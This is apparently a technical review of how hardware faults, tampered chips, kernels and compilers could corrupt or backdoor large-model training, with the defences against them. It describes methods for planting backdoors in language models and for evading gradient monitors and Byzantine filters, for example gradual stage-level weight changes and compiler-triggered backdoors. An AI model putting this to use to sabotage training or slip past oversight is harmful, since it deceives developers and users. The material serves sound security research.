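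"Healthy" here means that a replica has reached the latest step. The published description mentions no check that its weights are correct, so a rebuild can either remove a flip or copy it. Suppose one of 16 replicas has a flipped master weight, and each rebuild copies a randomly chosen replica. After enough rebuilds, all 16 will descend from the same original replica. Each original is equally likely to be the one, so the flip has a 1 in 16 chance of spreading to every replica and otherwise disappears. With a failure every 18 minutes, each replica would need rebuilding about every five hours, so this would take days rather than months.

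The copied state also passes through the host server's memory and then over a network connection separate from the one that carries gradients. An intruder on the host might be able to alter it there without touching the GPU's memory.

In the table below, 1,000 GPUs share the data, except in the hybrid row, and a single error occurs in one place.

| Corrupted item | Copies in the run | Who receives the error | How long it lasts |
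|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | One | Later layers in the same replica, then every replica through the averaged gradient | One step, but the resulting update remains |
| One replica's gradient | One, as each replica has different data | Every replica, at a thousandth of its size | One step, then fades from the optimizer state |
| Gradient total during adding | One | Every replica, at up to full size | One step, then fades from the optimizer state; the resulting update remains |
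| Gradient total being sent out, plain replicas | Up to 1,000 | Replicas further along the ring | The difference remains until the replicas synchronise or restart |
| Weight in a plain replica | 1,000 | That replica; others only through the average | Until a restart, which spreads it if that replica wrote the checkpoint |
| Working copy, sharded optimizer | 1,000 | That replica; others only through the average | Until the next update |
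| Master weight, hybrid sharding | One per replica, so 10 to 20 at Meta | Every GPU in that replica | Until a rebuild or restart, either of which may also spread it |
| Master weight, sharded | One | Every GPU after the next update | Until training reverses it or the developer returns to an earlier checkpoint |
| Optimizer state, sharded | One | Every GPU, through wrong updates to that weight | Fades over later steps, but checkpoints saved meanwhile include it |
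| Checkpoint file in storage | One per save, unless backed up | Every GPU that needs those weights after a restart | Until the developer discards that checkpoint; a hash taken earlier reveals the change |

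## What do accidental hardware errors do to a model in training?

Most accidental errors in a GPU's arithmetic leave the training loss looking normal, although the weights end up different. A minority cause a crash, lasting damage or a brief spike in the loss. Accidents are the best available evidence of how training responds to wrong arithmetic, since nobody has published a deliberate attack on a large run. But the experiments used models with at most eight billion weights, and accidental errors aren't designed to have a particular effect.

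### Why error correction misses faults in logic

ECC checks data from memory against check bits that the hardware calculated when it stored the data. If a faulty circuit multiplies 3 by 4 and gets 13, the hardware calculates check bits for 13, and every later check passes. Protection on network links likewise catches changes made in transit but not errors already in the data when it was sent.

Zheng and colleagues examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's training clusters and found that the faults were in the logic, not the memory. The units that calculate complex mathematical functions failed more often than the tensor cores, which multiply matrices. Many defects developed with use. Only a quarter showed up in tests before deployment, while 40 percent appeared after about a year. When the team replayed the work that had exposed each fault, some GPUs produced errors every time and others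 as rarely as once in 100 million attempts.

In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated the circuits of a data-centre GPU to find out how such faults affect the numbers it computes. They fixed one point in the circuit at 0 or 1, ran small test programs and compared the output with a healthy chip's. About 25,000 simulations produced silent corruption, and about 28,000 ended in a hang or an error that the hardware detected.

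Of the 600 million corrupted values, 51 percent were zeros, 48 percent were ordinary-looking wrong numbers and 1 percent were infinite or undefined. The share of zeros may be lower in real training, because the simulation's output memory started at zero. A fault that stopped a result from being written therefore left a zero, whereas in a training run it would often leave old data.

Faults in control logic often corrupted 20 to 75 percent of the output of one of the GPU's processor blocks, while faults in arithmetic units usually affected far fewer values. Fewer than 40 percent of the ordinary-looking wrong numbers differed from the correct value by a single bit. The exponent bits, which do the most harm when they flip, were the least likely to be wrong. Experiments that flip one random bit at a time therefore poorly reproduce the errors of a defective GPU.

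### Training on defective machines

Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, studied real hardware faults instead of simulated ones. They obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had taken out of service for computing wrong results, and paired each with a healthy one. Both machines in a pair ran the same training with the same data and order of operations. Healthy machines produced identical results down to the last bit, so any difference within a pair had to come from the defect.

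The team first compared each defective machine's results with the correct ones inside each layer of a model half the size of Llama 3 8B. After each comparison they overwrote the machine's values with the correct ones so that errors couldn't build up. Three of the machines made no errors in this test. On the worst, 2.9 percent of the values from the forward attention calculation were wrong, but the figure was below one in 60,000 on all except two machines. The errors came in bursts separated by long error-free periods.

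At its worst, one machine's backward pass produced values that were wrong by an average of nearly ten trillion times the correct value, though a relative error can be that large just because the correct value is close to zero. The comparisons slowed the machines, which made some of them fail less often, so the test probably understates how often errors occur.

Next, the team measured the effect on the gradient of a full eight-billion-weight model, resetting the weights to the correct values after each step. If *g* is the correct gradient and *g′* the one from the defective machine, the relative error is

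$$\frac{\lVert g'-g\rVert}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

where the double bars mean the overall length of the gradient, taken across all weights. The largest error at any step was 5.1 percent, and on 12 of the 15 machines it never reached 2 percent.

Finally, they let the errors accumulate over 2,500 steps of pretraining. The loss curves on all 15 machines were practically identical to those on the healthy machines, but the weights moved steadily further from the correct ones. One machine made no errors until step 450, and then its weights began to drift about as fast as those on machines that made far more errors. A few errors seem to be enough to make the weights diverge, and ordinary training then increases the difference.

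Weights that drift from those of a healthy run don't necessarily make a model worse, because shuffling the training data differently also changes the weights. Ma and colleagues tested the effect of drift by fine-tuning a model with seven billion weights on six sets of multiple-choice questions. In 28 of the 90 runs on defective machines, the model gave exactly the same test answers as the model trained on a healthy machine. In another 60, it answered some questions differently but lost at most three percentage points of accuracy, and sometimes gained. The answers changed about as much as when the team reshuffled the data on a healthy machine.

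The model scored zero in the other two runs, both on the same machine. In at least one of them, the loss spiked near the end of fine-tuning, too late for the model to recover. Spikes on other machines came earlier and did no lasting harm.

In a follow-up study, *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, Pei, Lausen and Karypis (2025) found that the outcome depends heavily on how stable the training is. They pretrained a 24-layer model on each of 12 defective machines. With conservative settings, the final loss was at most 0.17 percent higher than on a healthy machine. With a learning rate ten times as high, training went clearly worse on five machines and broke down completely on one of them. The healthy machine reached its best result at that high rate, so a developer who tunes for performance may also make the run more fragile.

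Training was particularly sensitive to errors early on, while the learning rate was still rising. When the team repeated the high-rate experiment from a healthy checkpoint saved after that stage, the worst loss was only 0.05 percent above normal.

Model size may matter too. One machine trained the standard model without errors, but produced undefined values when it trained a model with much wider layers. Pei and colleagues suggest that the larger model either put more load on the chip or pushed more numbers close to the limits of their format. Skipping the steps with undefined values didn't fix the run, because the gradients kept exploding.

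In both studies, the defective machine computed the whole model. In a large run, it would be one of hundreds or thousands of machines, which would usually dilute its errors, but the errors would also have far more than a few thousand steps to accumulate.

### From no visible effect to a crash

In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) give the most systematic count of outcomes. They simulated permanent faults in the circuits of Nvidia's H100 and collected over 6,000 error patterns. They then trained small GPT-2 models from scratch 7,664 times on 16 GPUs, corrupting the results on one GPU with error patterns that the chip's own checks had missed. The fault acted at every step in some runs and as rarely as once in a thousand steps in others.

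They judged each model by its *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between. Perplexity varied by up to 1 percent across healthy runs, so they counted any difference within that range as no change. The table gives the results for the smaller model, which has 124 million weights, in three low-precision number formats.

| Number format | Unchanged | Changed by more than 1 percent | Crashed |
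|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72% | 11% | 17% |
| BF16 | 67% | 6% | 27% |
| FP8 | 58% | 0.5% | 42% |

These percentages depend on the mix of faults and fault rates the team chose, so they don't give the odds for a real defective GPU. The comparison between formats is more informative. Training in FP8, which uses only eight bits per number, tends either to withstand an error or to fail outright. FP16 is more prone to errors that are large enough to damage the model but too small to stop the run.

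Many of the runs with no visible effect had faults that acted rarely. Tyagi and colleagues couldn't distinguish the final perplexity from normal when the fault acted in 1 percent of steps or fewer, but they saw degradation at 5 percent and above.

A *brief spike* usually occurs when an error produces an infinite or undefined loss. Training software commonly skips that update, and the next correct batches bring the loss back to normal. In the table, a run that recovers fully counts as unchanged.

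*Lasting damage* took several forms. If undefined values came too often, the software skipped so many updates that training stalled and the loss climbed. Other runs had no undefined values, but their loss settled above its normal level. With FP16 and a fault at every step, the typical model was as good as one trained without faults, with a perplexity of about 28.6, but the worst 5 percent ended above 192.

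In the least visible cases, the loss stayed normal while the weights drifted. Some of these models, which had 355 million weights, still did worse than healthy ones on two language tests. Ma and colleagues, by contrast, found that accuracy held up in fine-tuning. Models this small don't do very well on such tests anyway, so some of the drop may be ordinary variation between runs.

Infinite and undefined values make up only about 1 percent of corrupted numbers, but they can still cause a *crash*, because a persistent fault can corrupt many values at once and a single undefined value spreads through every sum that includes it. Crashes can also start outside the model's arithmetic. In one case at ByteDance, a GPU miscounted the tokens assigned to each expert in a mixture-of-experts model. The program then tried to split the data into pieces of the wrong size and stopped with an error message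 that pointed to correct code.

### The bits and operations that matter most

Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao showed in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that exponent bits matter most. Flipping bit *j* of the exponent, counting from 0, multiplies the number by 2 to the power of 2ʲ if the bit was 0 and divides it by the same amount if the bit was 1.

Gradients are often tiny, so many of their exponent bits are 0, and flipping a 0 to a 1 makes the gradient larger. A BF16 gradient of 0.000001 has the exponent 01101011, and flipping the fifth bit from the right multiplies the gradient by 65,536. Xia and colleagues countered this by multiplying every gradient by 32,768 during the backward pass and dividing it by the same number before the update. This changes the exponent in the example to 01111010, so the same flip divides the gradient by 65,536 instead.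 A gradient that is much too small does little harm, because it is only one contribution among many.

They tested this on two models with about 0.6 and 1 billion weights, corrupting ten random values at almost all of the 814 training steps. Without protection, the final loss rose by about 0.02. Rescaling the gradients removed 95 to 98 percent of that increase, which suggests that enlarged gradients caused nearly all of it. When they corrupted 100,000 values each time, unprotected training diverged.

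Findings differ on how harmful faults in the forward pass are. Altenbernd and colleagues found that almost all the faults that worsened the loss were in the backward pass. Tyagi and colleagues found that faults in the forward pass and in the gradients passed from layer to layer were among the most dangerous. At comparable fault rates, both kinds crashed about 60 percent of runs. Errors in the weight gradients had little effect, partly because averaging across 16 GPUs shrank them.

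Differences in the faults probably explain much of this. Altenbernd and colleagues corrupted a narrow part of one GPU's calculation, while Tyagi and colleagues replayed patterns that could damage whole patches or rows of a result. A large error in the forward pass can distort the gradients of many weights at once, so averaging protects less against it.

Xia and colleagues also explain why errors in attention's queries and keys are so hard to see. Attention calculates scores from the queries and keys, then converts those scores into shares that add up to one. A wrong score can make a token draw on the wrong part of the text, but the shares still add up to one. The numbers that reach later layers therefore look normal in size, even though the model is learning from the wrong connections.

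*Gradient clipping* limits much of the damage by shrinking the whole gradient when its length exceeds a limit τ:

$$\tilde g = \frac{\tau}{\lVert g\rVert}\,g$$

When Altenbernd and colleagues switched clipping off, one corrupted gradient made Adam's average of squared gradients infinite, and the affected weights stopped learning. But clipping multiplies a gradient of infinite length by zero, so the model learns nothing from that batch and continues in the direction of earlier updates. In a data-parallel run, one faulty GPU could therefore waste a step's work on thousands of others, though the team tested only a single GPU.

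### Tolerating accidents and tolerating attacks

A model that withstands random errors may still be vulnerable to chosen ones of the same size. If an error of length *e* points in a random direction among *n* weights, the part of it that lies along any particular direction is typically about

$$\frac{e}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The square root of eight billion, the number of weights, is about 90,000, so a random error of 5 percent pushes the gradient in the direction an attacker wants by less than one part in a million. An attacker who could choose the error would get the full 5 percent, and a monitor that recorded only the gradient's length would show little difference. Real defects aren't perfectly random, since the same circuit fails in similar ways each time, but there is no reason for them to push the gradient towards a backdoor.

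The experiments support this distinction, at least for sabotage. In Tyagi and colleagues' runs, realistic faults in 1 percent of steps had no measurable effect on perplexity. Altenbernd and colleagues started faults about as often, each lasting one to five steps, but targeted the two matrix multiplications where faults did the most damage. They also chose exponent bits that changed numbers substantially without often producing undefined values. After 10,000 steps, their models of 60 million to 1.3 billion weights were only as good as models trained without faults had been 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier. Part of the difference between the two studies' results comes from training on one GPU instead of 16, but choosing where the faults struck probably mattered a lot.

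The contrast between chosen and random errors is sharper in finished models. Coalson and colleagues needed only 5 to 25 chosen bit flips to make language models comply with most harmful requests, whereas Xia and colleagues corrupted ten random values hundreds of times and raised the loss by 0.02. Attacking a training run would be harder than attacking a finished model, because the weights keep changing.

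The accidents also show that the loss curve is an unreliable sign of hardware errors. One of Ma and colleagues' machines made errors in both the layer and gradient tests, yet its pretraining loss matched that of the healthy machine. The loss measures how well the model predicts ordinary text, and very different sets of weights can do that equally well. A backdoor whose trigger never appears in the training text could leave the loss unchanged for the same reason. The developer wouldn't notice the drift in the weights either, since measuring it requires a second run that repeats the same computation bit for bit, without the errors.

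Crude sabotage is easier to notice, but people can easily mistake it for an accident or a bug. ByteDance engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint. The loss spiked at different steps in at least six of them, while others ran normally. Only this inconsistency led the engineers to suspect the hardware, and they eventually traced the problem to a defective GPU. A saboteur who caused faults at irregular intervals could produce the same pattern.

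## Could compromised chips or kernels steer training by biasing gradients slightly?

A small error that always biases gradients in the same direction can ruin a model if many devices add it at every step, and rounding errors in a popular attention kernel have done this by accident. Planting a particular backdoor this way is much harder, because the attacker has to know which direction to bias the gradients. Researchers have planted backdoors in small models, but only by controlling whole machines or the training code. Nobody has published an attack on pretraining that works from inside a chip or a kernel.

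### Dishonest workers

Most of the theory comes from research on *Byzantine* workers, machines in a distributed training job that may send anything, through malice or malfunction. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) considers a trusted server that combines the gradients sent by each worker, and proves that no weighted average is safe from even one Byzantine worker that knows what the others will send. For example, if nine honest workers send values for one model weight that add up to 18, an attacker controlling a tenth can make the average of all ten −5 by sending −68.

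Instead of averaging, their alternative, Krum, uses the one gradient closest to its nearest neighbours, which excludes an outlier like −68. The guarantee holds if slightly more than half of the workers are honest and their gradients aren't too noisy.

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that harmful contributions can get past Krum and similar rules, which rely on such contributions looking unusual. Honest workers send different values because each has different data, so corrupt workers can all send the same slightly shifted value and still be closer to the middle than some honest ones. The corrupt workers can estimate the normal spread from their own data alone.

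The team trained small image classifiers on 51 workers. In the sabotage test below, a fifth of the workers shifted every weight by one standard deviation. In the backdoor tests, about a quarter of the workers kept their shifts within a fifth of a standard deviation. *Trimmed mean* discards extreme values before averaging, and *Bulyan* combines trimmed mean with Krum.

| Combining rule | Share of accuracy lost to sabotage, CIFAR-10 | Backdoor success, handwritten digits | Backdoor success, CIFAR-10 |
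|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 37% | 7% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 100% | 81% |
| Krum | 66% | 100% | 95% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 99.9% | 84% |

Plain averaging, which large training runs use, did best in every column because the honest workers diluted the shift. But it isn't a reliable defence. With a stronger attack on the digit classifier, the backdoor worked every time under plain averaging too, and ordinary accuracy fell by only half a percentage point.

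Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that any rule that considers only the current step can leave a permanent error. They proposed that each worker send a running average of its recent gradients. Averaging mostly cancels the random differences between honest workers, which makes a consistent shift easier to spot. This improved results against several attacks on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers. They also proved that averaging, combined with a suitable robust rule, removes the permanent error. Corrupt workers then slow training but can't stop it from converging, provided that they are a small enough minority and the same workers are corrupt throughout. No robust rule works once more than half of the workers are corrupt.

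### Drift against noise

Suppose *n* replicas train a model and a fraction *f* of them add a bias *d* to the gradient for one weight. Let σ be the normal random variation in that gradient from one replica to another. The bias moves the average by *fd* at each step. Over *T* steps, leaving out the learning rate, the two effects add up to

$$\text{drift} = f\,d\,T, \qquad \text{noise} \approx \sigma\sqrt{\frac{T}{n}}$$

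If ten of 1,000 replicas are tampered with and each has a bias of 0.1σ, the drift exceeds the noise after 1,000 steps. This takes 100,000 steps if only one replica is tampered with, and one step if all 1,000 are. Averaging over more replicas reduces the noise but not a bias shared by a fixed fraction of them.

A defender can use the same arithmetic to detect the bias. In a single replica's record, the bias grows as *dT* and the noise as σ√*T*, so the bias overtakes the noise after about 100 steps. A monitor that covered billions of weights would need several thousand steps, because after only 100, some healthy weights would have drifted just as far by chance. If every replica has the same bias, the defender has no healthy one to compare with.

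These formulas make slow steering look easier than it is, because they assume that nothing pushes back. Once a weight has moved away from the value that suits ordinary text, later gradients pull it towards that value. If the pull is *h* times the distance moved, the weight stops at a distance of

$$x = \frac{f\,d}{h}$$

If the weight matters for ordinary text, *h* is large and the attacker can shift it only by a small, fixed amount, however long the run lasts. When ordinary text hardly depends on the weight, *h* is close to zero and the weight drifts until weight decay balances the bias. In the example with ten tampered replicas, Adam would move such a weight steadily by about 3 percent of the learning rate per step. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the weight would move by about 0.2 in 100,000 steps, even with the usual weight decay, which is four times the size of a weight of 0.05. A backdoor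 with a rare trigger could depend on changes of this kind, but the attacker would have to work out which changes to make.

In one accidental case, later gradients were too weak to correct biased rounding errors, and training failed. GPT-2 models trained in BF16 with the FlashAttention kernel could learn normally for several thousand steps before the loss suddenly exploded. Users had reported the problem for over two years before *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (Qiu and Yao, 2025) explained it. Rounding normally raises numbers about as often as it lowers them, so the errors mostly cancel. In one layer, the numbers being added made the errors mostly go in one direction, and each error fed into the weights through a pattern that barely changed between tokens or steps, so the errors built up. A small change to the kernel that removed the bias made training stable.

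The case shows that a tiny, consistent bias on every GPU can wreck a training run and be very hard to trace. However, the run failed obviously, and nobody had designed the bias to produce a particular result.

### Small biases in language models

*Go With The Flow* (September 2025) described work on training language models with Byzantine machines as "non-existent". Several experiments have appeared since, mostly on training that volunteers or separate organisations run together over the internet.

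In *SENTINEL* (2026), Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues pretrained a 600-million-weight model for 5,000 steps on 128 workers arranged in a pipeline. A quarter of the workers at each stage were malicious. Trusted checkers between the stages compared activations and gradients with running averages of earlier ones. The checkers caught nearly all the crude attacks, such as sending zeros instead of activations, which raised the final loss from 3.82 to 11.76 without the checks.

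The checkers caught none of the workers that reversed the sign of a random 1 percent of the values in the gradients passed between stages. The final loss rose by 0.17 to 3.99, which makes perplexity about 19 percent higher. Dolatabadi and colleagues consider the damage from undetected attacks limited and prove that such attacks can move the result only a bounded distance from a good solution, but that rise in perplexity would be a serious loss of quality for a commercial model. In a larger test with four billion weights and 176 workers, the system identified about two thirds of the malicious workers. These tests covered only sabotage, and a bound on the ordinary loss doesn't rule out a backdoor.

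The clearest evidence that small, consistent changes add up comes from work with a benign purpose. In *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training*, Huang, Shao and Baluta (2026) considered organisations that fine-tune a model together and later want to prove that it learned from their data. The organisations train on text with a hidden statistical signal, while the server filters out unusual updates. A strong filter removed the existing watermarks the researchers tested, but it failed to remove a new watermark for which they adjusted each update to look ordinary. When 3.3 percent of the data for a Qwen model had the watermark, the chance of seeing such a strong signal without training on the watermarked data was 1.8 percent. At 13.3 percent, the chance was about one in 20 billion. However, a useful backdoor has to control the model's answer, not just leave a faint trace as a watermark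 does.

Backdoors can also build up without early warning. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes one attacker among 16 machines fine-tuning a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. On the worst-affected honest machine, the attack success rate stayed near its normal level for twelve rounds and then climbed sharply. Even a developer who knew the trigger would have found little by testing the model during those twelve rounds.

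### What the attacker has to know

In this research, a dishonest worker is a whole machine running the attacker's software. To plant their backdoor, Baruch and colleagues had the dishonest workers train the current model on images marked with the trigger and then trim the result to the normal range. These workers had the full model, the images and the labels.

A chip receives far less information. In a matrix multiplication, it gets two blocks of numbers and an instruction to multiply them. Nothing in the blocks identifies the layer, the document or the topic. To steer the model towards a backdoor, the attacker would need to know which changes to the current weights produce it, which of those weights the chip holds, and where they are in each block. All of this can change when the developer alters the model or divides it differently among the GPUs.

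Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, tested an attacker with a similarly narrow view. The attacker controlled only the second of four pipeline stages used to fine-tune a one-billion-weight Llama model, and had no direct access to the text. Before fine-tuning began, the attacker trained a backdoored copy of the public base model, changing only that stage, and recorded how its weights differed from the original. During fine-tuning, the attacker added this difference to the stage's weights in small steps.

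The finished model answered 94 percent of harmful requests that contained the trigger, compared with about 20 percent without the attack. After further safety training, the backdoor still worked on more than 60 percent of such requests. When the attacker made the whole change at the start, the same safety training removed the backdoor, so gradual changes may last longer as well as being harder to notice.

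The attacker needed the base model and had to know exactly which layers were in the stage. Ersoy and colleagues point out that an attacker could prepare a separate change for every possible stage. That wouldn't help in pretraining, which starts from secret random weights instead of a public model.

The amount of tampering required is probably not the main obstacle. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) studies backdoors planted through training text, and its title states the main finding. Each poisoned document contains both the trigger and the desired response, and ordinary training turns these into weight changes. An attacker working through a chip would have to supply equivalent numerical changes without the text.

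Weakening a model requires almost none of this knowledge. The sign reversals in *SENTINEL* were random, and the rounding bias in GPT-2 did not depend on any particular text.

### Tampered kernels, libraries and compilers

Software above the chip has more information about the computation than the chip does. A kernel receives the shapes of its matrices, which often indicate the type of layer. A compiler receives the chain of operations it rewrites, which may run from the tokens to the loss.

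Code at the top of the stack can largely avoid the information problem. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, altered the code that computes the loss so that it made poisoned examples from the real ones during training. The altered code planted backdoors in ImageNet classifiers, including one triggered by a single pixel, although the attacker never saw the data or the finished model. But developers are more likely to review training code like this than a compiled kernel.

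An operation can also do harm while every output looks valid. *Dropout* switches off randomly chosen neurons during training so that the model doesn't rely too heavily on any one. *Dropout Attacks* (2023) describes a corrupted version that picks the neurons deliberately. Any one choice could have happened by chance, so nothing looks wrong in a log of the operation's inputs and outputs.

Published compiler attacks affect finished models. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) modified the TVM compiler to add a hidden check for a trigger to the program it produces. The backdoor worked on every input containing the trigger and didn't change the output on any others. The text trigger, a particular pattern of repeated words or characters, doesn't occur anywhere in Wikipedia, so ordinary tests would almost certainly miss it. Retraining the model doesn't remove the backdoor, because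 it isn't in the weights.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, achieved a similar result with unmodified compilers. Compilers reorder arithmetic to save time, and in the models the team measured, this changed the outputs by less than a millionth. The team built models that magnify such differences enough to switch on a backdoor. Across six models and three compilers, the trigger worked every time after compilation. Before compilation, it had no effect and four backdoor detectors found nothing.

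In that attack, the attacker supplies the model and the compiler only activates the backdoor. Chen and colleagues also tested 100 of the most popular models on the sharing site Hugging Face, and for 31 of them found inputs whose answer changed after compilation. They searched for inputs on which the model's top two answers were almost tied, so the result is evidence that these models are fragile, not that they contain planted backdoors.

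Attackers have plausible ways to get malicious code into this layer. *(A)iSpy* (2026) considers packages that promise faster performance and install themselves, without special privileges, as extensions to the software that runs models. According to *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), the security company Protect AI has found the first confirmed compiler-level backdoors outside research. Clifford and colleagues note that compilation for training offers openings too, but they didn't test any. Such a backdoor would have to get into the weights to survive if the developer later ran the model with a different compiler.

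### Filtering, recomputing and checking the code

Robust averaging is hard to use in large-scale training. The usual ring exchange passes along running totals, but a robust rule has to compare individual gradients. With 1,000 replicas, Krum would compare about half a million pairs of full gradients at every step. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) presents RandEigen, the filter that failed to remove the new watermark. RandEigen needs much less computation, and the amount grows roughly in proportion to the number of workers and weights. Keeping a history also takes a lot of memory. For a model the size of Reflection's Beam, an FP32 running average would take up two terabytes for each replica.

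These rules can harm training even when every worker is honest. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier on data in which two digits made up three quarters of the examples. Under Krum and two median-based rules, the classifier learned only those two digits, because the rules treated gradients from the other digits as outliers. Karimireddy and colleagues warn of similar trouble in language tasks, which often include rare but important examples.

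Recomputing part of the work on other hardware can reveal a fault that every device in the cluster shares. Random checks are especially likely to catch slow steering, because it takes so many steps. If a developer secretly picks an average of one step in every 1,000 to recompute, a bias that lasts 5,000 steps has less than a 1 percent chance of avoiding every check. This assumes that each check covers a tampered device and can detect the bias. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) uses a hidden schedule of this kind and does the recomputation in a protected part of a processor. Its checks have to tolerate small numerical differences, so it accounts separately for tampering within that tolerance.

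Developers can remove the need for that tolerance by making different chips produce identical bits. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) did this on three types of GPU for models with up to 117 million weights. All three came from Nvidia, so the experiment didn't test whether chips from different vendors would match. *Verde* (2025) instead fixes the order of every calculation, which made training a one-billion-weight Llama model take about 60 percent longer. Repeating only a few steps would avoid most of the computation of a second run, but the main run would still have to use the slower operations throughout.

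Checks on kernels are improving, but they cover only part of the problem. *Racer* (2026) uses symbolic reasoning instead of sample inputs to test whether two GPU kernels compute the same thing. This could in principle expose a branch that runs only on a rare trigger. Many earlier tools looked for errors in how parallel threads coordinate, and some proofs of what a kernel computes covered only simple operations that treat each number separately. A related tool, TrainVerify, proves that a plan for dividing training among GPUs is mathematically equivalent to the original model. According to *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026), another tool, TTrace, compares intermediate results with those of a reference run, which provides evidence but not proof.

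A proof of mathematical equivalence can miss a bias in rounding. Qiu and Yao found two mathematically equal formulas for the same quantity in the attention kernel, but training collapsed with one and was stable with the other. A kernel check would therefore have to cover the low-precision arithmetic in the compiled program that the GPUs run. Even then, it would depend on the chip executing each instruction correctly.

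## What could a malicious circuit hidden in an accelerator do?

A hidden circuit can make an accelerator give wrong answers to inputs that an attacker chooses. Researchers have shown this on small image classifiers, with circuits that usually enlarge the accelerator by a few percent or less. But all of these circuits act while a finished model is running. No published experiment appears to test one against training, where it would have to activate at the right moment in a changing computation and affect the saved weights.

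### Trigger and payload

A *hardware trojan* is a malicious change to a chip's circuit that stays inactive until its *trigger* detects a rare condition, such as a particular value on a set of wires or a counter reaching its limit. Its *payload* then does the damage. *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (Clements and Lao, 2018) suggests a simple payload, a switch that normally passes on the correct result but substitutes the attacker's value once the trigger fires. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025), a review that covers only accelerators for running trained models, describes other payloads that leak data or waste power.

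Some tampering needs no separate trigger. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) considers a supplier who alters a chip's multiplying units to wear out early, so that the chip passes its factory tests but starts making errors later. Many of the accidental defects in ByteDance's GPUs also developed with use, so operators could easily mistake this sabotage for ordinary ageing.

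### Where a trojan could get in

Chip companies buy ready-made parts of their designs from other firms, and any of those parts could contain a trojan. Someone could also alter the design files in transit. Xilinx, now part of AMD, encrypts the design of its neural-network accelerator, but *Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2023) notes that the encryption standard has known weaknesses, so an outsider could decrypt the design, change it and encrypt it again.

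Design tools turn a written description of the chip into logic gates and then into a layout. A compromised tool could add logic that no engineer wrote. The factory could also change the finished layout before making the chip. Warnecke and colleagues point out that one dishonest party in this chain is often enough to insert a malicious circuit.

Large GPUs also go through a packaging plant, which mounts the processor beside its memory stacks and could in principle add or swap a part. Later, someone could replace a whole card with an altered one. This would affect fewer machines than earlier tampering, and the attacker would need a convincing copy of a very complex product. The experiments below don't cover packaging or card replacement.

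### Experiments on neural-network accelerators

Clements and Lao simulated the first such attack in software. They assumed that a company wires a trained network permanently into a chip, so the factory can read all its weights. The attacker picks one image as the trigger and calculates which neurons to disturb when that image appears. In a seven-layer classifier of handwritten digits, disturbing about two of the 5,880 neurons in the fifth layer was enough to cause a wrong answer, and disturbing about 23 was enough to cause a particular wrong answer. The classifier's answers to ordinary test images stayed the same. Clements and Lao only sketched the circuit, so they had no figure for its size.

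Most accelerators run whatever model the customer loads, and that model often doesn't exist when the chip is made. Warnecke and colleagues therefore designed a trojan that the attacker can program after the chip is in use. It sits in the part of the accelerator that fetches weights from memory. The attacker gets a copy of the model from a device in use, works out a small set of weight changes that create a backdoor, and loads the new values into the trojan. Whenever the accelerator fetches one of the original weights, the trojan substitutes the attacker's value. The copy in memory never changes, so checksums of the stored weights don't detect the substitution.

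The team added this trojan to Xilinx's accelerator design and ran it on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be rearranged after manufacture. When the trojan substituted 30 weights, the accelerator classified stop signs that had a trigger patch as right-of-way signs 78 percent of the time. Accuracy on ordinary signs stayed at about 94 percent. The trojan enlarged the design by 0.24 percent and didn't slow it down. But the team loaded the attacker's values by reconfiguring the FPGA, which isn't possible on a GPU. A trojan in a GPU would need its own hidden way to receive updates, or help from tampered firmware.

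*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) made the circuit simpler by moving part of the backdoor into the model. The attacker alters the weights so that one to three neurons respond unusually strongly to a small patch. Without the circuit, the model still classifies images with the patch correctly. On the tampered chip, a circuit checks only the sign or exponent bits of those neurons' outputs and raises the score of the attacker's class when the outputs are high enough. The attack succeeded on 93 to 100 percent of images with the patch with the circuit and on at most 0.6 percent without it. Neural Cleanse and one other tool that searches models for backdoors never flagged the altered models.

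This attacker must control both the model file and the chip. On an accelerator that runs many models, they must also control the compiler, so that it sends the altered neurons to the tampered part of the chip. Amgain and colleagues estimated the circuit's size and power with design software for an old 45-nanometre process, without making a chip. They excluded GPUs from their study.

*FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026) inserts a trojan by modifying FINN, an open-source design tool that turns a trained network into an FPGA circuit. The modified tool adds a counter and a payload to the network's last layer. The payload changes the scores of chosen classes, either on every fifth image or on every image from the fifth onwards. In the worst case, accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 93 to 10 percent. FINN's own check missed the trojan because it tests one input and then resets the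 circuit, so the counter never reaches five.

| Attack | Device | Model and images | Added circuit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clements and Lao | Software simulation | Seven-layer classifiers; digits and CIFAR-10 | Not measured | 95–100% of trigger images misclassified |
| Warnecke and colleagues | Xilinx accelerator on an FPGA | VGG-16; traffic signs | 0.24% | 78% attack success |
| Amgain and colleagues | Circuit designed but not made | LeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18; four image sets | Up to 0.1% more area and 3.4% more power | 93–100% attack success |
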